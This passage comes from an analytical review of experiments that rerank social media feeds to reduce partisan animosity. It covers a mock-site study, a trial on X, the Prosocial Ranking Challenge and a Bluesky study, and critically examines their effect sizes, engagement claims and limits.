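The team also asked whether the site threatened users' freedom of expression or tried to manipulate them, pressure them or make decisions for them. People who saw content warnings agreed much more strongly than any other group that it did, with effects from d = 0.57 to 0.77. These are the largest effects in either experiment and would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Jia and colleagues suggest that this resentment explains why warnings did less to reduce animosity.

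They also say the warnings backfired among conservatives, but the evidence for this is weak. Republicans who saw warnings averaged 2.3 points more animosity than Republicans who read the engagement feed, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. Democrats who saw warnings averaged 6.7 points less than Democrats who read that feed, but the test for whether the parties responded differently to the feeds was not significant (p = .40).

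Downranking and remove-and-replace raised no such concerns, even though remove-and-replace took posts out of the feed and a warning only put a click in front of them. The obvious difference is that people could see the warnings, while readers of the other feeds couldn't tell that posts had been moved or replaced. Their answers show that invisible reranking doesn't feel like censorship, but not that people would accept it once a platform announced it, as a platform that wanted to be open about its values would have to do.

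#### Time on the feed

The claim about engagement is the weakest of the three. The team measured engagement as time on the feed. Readers spent an average of 488 seconds on the downranking feed and 400 seconds on the engagement feed, a difference that was not significant (p = .30). Stanford HAI reported that users were "just as engaged" and quoted Jia as saying that ranking by societal values "won't compromise users' engagement".

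The difference in time spent on the two feeds was not significant, but the times varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. The standard deviation for the downranking feed was 1,106 seconds, more than twice the average. Among Republicans it was 1,676 seconds, which suggests that a few people left the page open while doing something else. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 75 seconds less on the downranking feed to about 250 seconds more. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of nearly a fifth of users' time, which would worry a platform, or a gain of more than half.

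Readers of the remove-and-replace feed spent 337 seconds on it, 16 percent less than readers of the engagement feed. A simple test on the published figures gives a p-value of about .06, so this difference may also be due to chance, but it is hardly evidence that engagement held up.

To show that two feeds are equally engaging, researchers would have to decide in advance on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. A platform might, for example, tolerate a loss of 5 percent, or 20 seconds out of 400. Jia and colleagues had about 200 people per feed, but an experiment would need about 5,000 to detect a loss of that size reliably, even if times varied only as much as they did in the engagement group, which had the smaller spread.

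The participants had also agreed to read 60 posts as part of a study, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. They had a reason to finish whether or not the feed interested them, and they had no friends on the site and no reason to come back the next day. Whether people return matters most to a platform, and a study of a single visit to a mock site can't measure that.

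## Whether the effect holds on real feeds

Experiments on real platforms had given little reason to expect that changing a feed would change how people feel about the other party. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on affective polarization. In a later seven-week experiment on X, switching people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds had no significant effect either. Yet on Jia and colleagues' mock site, readers of the chronological feed had less animosity than readers of the engagement feed.

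Jia and colleagues suggest that their setting explains the difference. Their feed contained only political posts, all their participants leaned toward a party, and participants answered questions right after reading. A real feed mixes politics with everything else, and researchers usually ask about attitudes days or weeks later. If that is why the laboratory effect was so large, downranking should also have a smaller effect on a real platform.

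### The trial on X

Piccardi and colleagues published the first direct test in *Science* in November 2025. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose "For You" feed, the one X's algorithm selects, was at least 5 percent political. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the researchers' server each time they opened the feed. A language model there flagged political posts that expressed at least four of the eight antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity factors, which the team called AAPA posts. The server then returned the feed in a new order after a delay of about three seconds, the same for everyone.

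The trial consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved AAPA posts far down the feeds of the treated half. In the second, with 529 people, it added AAPA posts that matched the reader's politics. These posts came from other participants' feeds, so this experiment changed what was in the feed as well as its order. All feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days to provide a baseline, and the treatment ran for the next seven. Recruitment lasted from July 7 to August 14, 2024, a period that included an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race.

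Before the treatment began, 10.6 percent of the posts people viewed were AAPA posts, or about 17 of the average 158 posts a day. Downranking cut exposure to these posts by 91.2 percent compared with the control group, while the other experiment raised it by 23.1 percent.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Fewer AAPA posts | More AAPA posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after the trial | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
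| Warmth toward the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Each figure is a difference from the control group, with its 95 percent interval. Piccardi and colleagues measured people's feelings as they scrolled by placing short questions in the feed, on cards shaped like posts. Calm and excitement didn't change. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant in the survey after the trial, which asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week.

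The effects on warmth the day after the trial were only just significant (p = .035 and .036). But they came from two separate groups of people and went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Combining them gives a p-value of about .003, which is considerably better evidence than either experiment provides alone, and the answers given within the feed show the same pattern. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers had planned for a 95 percent chance of detecting a 2-point effect, but the confidence intervals were wider than that plan implies. If the true effect of downranking is 2 points, a repeat of the same size would find it significant only about half the time.

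Oddly, removing nine tenths of the AAPA posts had about as much effect as adding a quarter more, although the first change was four times as large. The added posts may have been worse, since ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, a news report on the *Science* paper, says they scored higher on the hostility scale. They also matched the reader's politics, so they presumably attacked the other party, while the posts that moved down included attacks on the reader's own side. The similarity may also be due to chance, since the intervals are wide enough to allow for a large difference between the two effects.

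Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked afterward whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2 percent said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the team hadn't made. The team also detected no difference between the parties, but the two experiments included only 425 Republicans in total, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

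In an exploratory analysis, people ended up colder toward the other party if more of the posts they saw expressed partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or a biased view of politicized facts. These are some of the factors that hostile wording alone can trigger under the laboratory prompts, so the result fits the suspicion that tone accounts for most of the effect. The data that Piccardi and colleagues released include answers from before and after the trial about support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence, but the abstract of the *Science* paper reports effects only on animosity and emotions.

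### Why a chronological feed might do less

Martin Saveski, who led the trial with Piccardi and Jia, attributes the earlier null results to what those studies changed. They demoted posts from like-minded users or switched people to a chronological feed, whereas this trial reranked the posts likely to polarize (University of Washington, *Social media research tool can reduce polarization*, 2025). A chronological feed can still be full of insults if the accounts a person follows post a lot of them.

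Outside experts disagreed about whether the trial conflicts with earlier research. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello describes the trial as a direct challenge to the findings of Guess and colleagues. Walter Quattrociocchi, also a computer scientist, thinks the trial helps reconcile the mixed evidence, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

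Quattrociocchi's reading seems better. The researchers changed different things, so both results can be right. But the explanation doesn't fit the laboratory result, where chronological order worked as well as downranking, perhaps only because the engagement feed started with the most popular posts. The X trial had no chronological group, so we can't tell how much of its 2-point effect a simpler change would have achieved.

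### How much two points is

Downranking made ratings of the other party warmer by about 5.4 points in the two laboratory experiments combined, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and by 2.11 points on X. If ratings on X were as spread out as those in the first laboratory experiment, the effect there would be about 0.09 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with the downranked feed would then be warmer toward the other party than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 53% of the time, compared with about 56% in the laboratory.

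The drop from 5 points in the laboratory to 2 on X isn't certain either. The two intervals overlap, running from about 2 to 8 in the laboratory and from 0.15 to 4.06 on X, and a gap this large could arise by chance perhaps one time in 14 if the true effects were equal. Jia and colleagues' explanation does predict a smaller effect on X, because only about a third of the posts there were political and the final question came a day after the treatment ended. The estimate from within the feed was larger, at 3.24 points, which also suggests that some of the effect fades quickly, though the difference between 3.24 and the final 2.11 is well within the margin of error.

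Most accounts of the trial equate its 2-point shift with three years of change in American polarization. In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, Jia uses the comparison to argue that the shift is bigger than it sounds. The three-year figure is roughly right, if slightly low. Polarization rose by an average of about 0.58 points a year from 1978 to 2016, so 2.11 points is closer to four years of change.

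The comparison's implication is more doubtful. Three years sounds large mainly because the national trend is slow, and the same 2 points is about a tenth of the total rise. The historical change has also lasted, while the team measured the trial's effect a day after the trial. The interval is also very wide, running from about eleven weeks to almost six years at the team's own rate of conversion.

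Nobody knows how long the 2-point change lasted. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, quoted in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, says the effects might fade or build up over time. In the megastudy, most of the effect on animosity was gone after two weeks. Piccardi and colleagues reply that a platform would apply its ranking continuously, so the effect of a single exposure wouldn't need to last. That is reasonable, but it holds only if people don't get used to the calmer feed.

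### What it costs a platform

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported no significant effect on engagement, but that finding had changed by the time the paper appeared in *Science*. According to ScienceBlog, people with the downranked feed spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time on X and fewer likes.

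Downranking reduced engagement on the first real platform where the researchers tried it, which counts against the laboratory claim that ranking by societal values needn't do so. The higher reaction rates are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that the remaining posts interested people at least as much, but total time still matters to a platform that sells advertising.

### Five other rankers over six months

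Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report a much larger and longer trial. They invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these five algorithms or to a control group. A browser extension changed people's feeds across Facebook, Reddit and X. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and by the final survey in January participants had been using their new feeds for three to four months.

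| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
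| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

None of the five used the antidemocratic score. The closest was Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which used Perspective, a set of Google classifiers that rate text for qualities such as toxicity. Bernstein was one of the judges and Saveski is one of the authors, so the trial isn't fully independent of the earlier work.

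Averaged over all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the control group would be more polarized than a randomly chosen person with a new feed about 51 times in 100. The result was significant at the .05 level, but it was one of ten primary outcomes the team had registered, and it might not remain significant after a correction for all ten. The result is more credible because all five rankers had estimates in the same direction and the team had said in advance that it would pool them.

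Stray and colleagues also report a 1.5-point fall in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and their warmth toward the other. They compare this with the 2.1 points on X and suggest that such findings may be replicable, but Piccardi's team measured only warmth toward the other party. In the Challenge, people became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, so their warmth toward the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 points.

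There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in the Challenge than in Piccardi's study on X. Piccardi's team told participants to use X only in the browser, whereas people in the Challenge could still read unaltered feeds on their phones. The Challenge also didn't require a minimum amount of politics in a person's feed. And its rankers mostly tried to add or promote good posts. Of the two versions, only the one that also moved hostile posts down had a significant effect, which hints that downranking matters. But the difference between the versions wasn't significant, and Add News did just as well without targeting hostile posts.

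#### Time and experience

The claim in the paper's subtitle, less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", is true of only one of the three platforms. Active time rose by about 19 seconds a day on X but fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. The increase on X contrasts with the loss of time in Piccardi's trial, possibly because most of the Challenge's rankers gave people something in exchange for what they moved or removed. Diverse Approval was the exception, and it significantly reduced time on X. The overall result for X supports Stray and colleagues' conclusion that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one, even for its own business.

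People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, with the team's index falling by 0.038 standard deviations, a little more than polarization did. Most of the drop came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that people find both bad news and challenges to their beliefs unpleasant. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on experience, which makes it the most promising of the five for a platform that wants to reduce polarization without making its users' experience worse.

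The team found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, empathy between the parties, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. As in the megastudy and the laboratory, animosity was easier to change than more serious antidemocratic attitudes.

### What people post

All these experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so the people writing the posts had no reason to write differently. If a whole platform changed its ranking, politicians, journalists and other heavy posters might see their insults reach fewer people and write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues add that less polarized people share less polarizing material, which would improve their friends' feeds too. They therefore expect a larger effect from a platform-wide change than from their trial.

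A 2026 *Nature* study of Bluesky offers some indirect support. The researchers compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and with a "diversified extremity" feed. The diversified feed limited the influence of the small number of users who post the most extreme material, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for social media*. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that readers of the diversified feed saw less toxic and morally outraged content than readers of the engagement feed. They also judged more accurately how acceptable it was to post toxic content, and they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

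The finding about acceptability matters most here because people who think everyone else tolerates insults may be more willing to post them. A feed that corrects this belief could therefore reduce how much hostile content people write, but that effect on behavior is still an inference. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, and plan to report separately on how toxic they were.

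Reranking could also give people an incentive to evade it. Jia and colleagues warned that once people know a model pushes down insults, some will find contemptuous wording that it doesn't recognize. The trial showed a small effect after a few months of continuous use, in feeds that no one was trying to manipulate. That doesn't support the claim in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the Challenge team, that the effects of an algorithmic change are "permanent, and potentially compounding".

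### Who took part, and when

The trials on X and in the Challenge both depended on Americans willing to let researchers alter their feeds. On one of the two recruitment platforms for the X trial, 4,293 people began the screening and only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because the others had unsuitable devices or browsers. The team then excluded about a quarter of those it screened because their feeds had too little politics. The average X user would see fewer AAPA posts to begin with, so reranking would probably change their attitudes less. In the Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. Neither team found signs that dropout rates differed between groups, so the comparisons are probably fair, but they apply to unusually patient volunteers.

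Both extensions also worked only in desktop browsers, while most people read social media on their phones. Saveski told Scientific American that a version for apps is technically harder but the team is exploring it. A platform could rerank the feed in its own app without an extension.

The timing may have inflated the results. In comments to Science Media Centre Spain, Quattrociocchi warns that an election campaign makes people more emotionally sensitive to hostile posts. The X trial took place during an unusually turbulent summer in American politics, and the Challenge's final survey closed on the day of the presidential inauguration.
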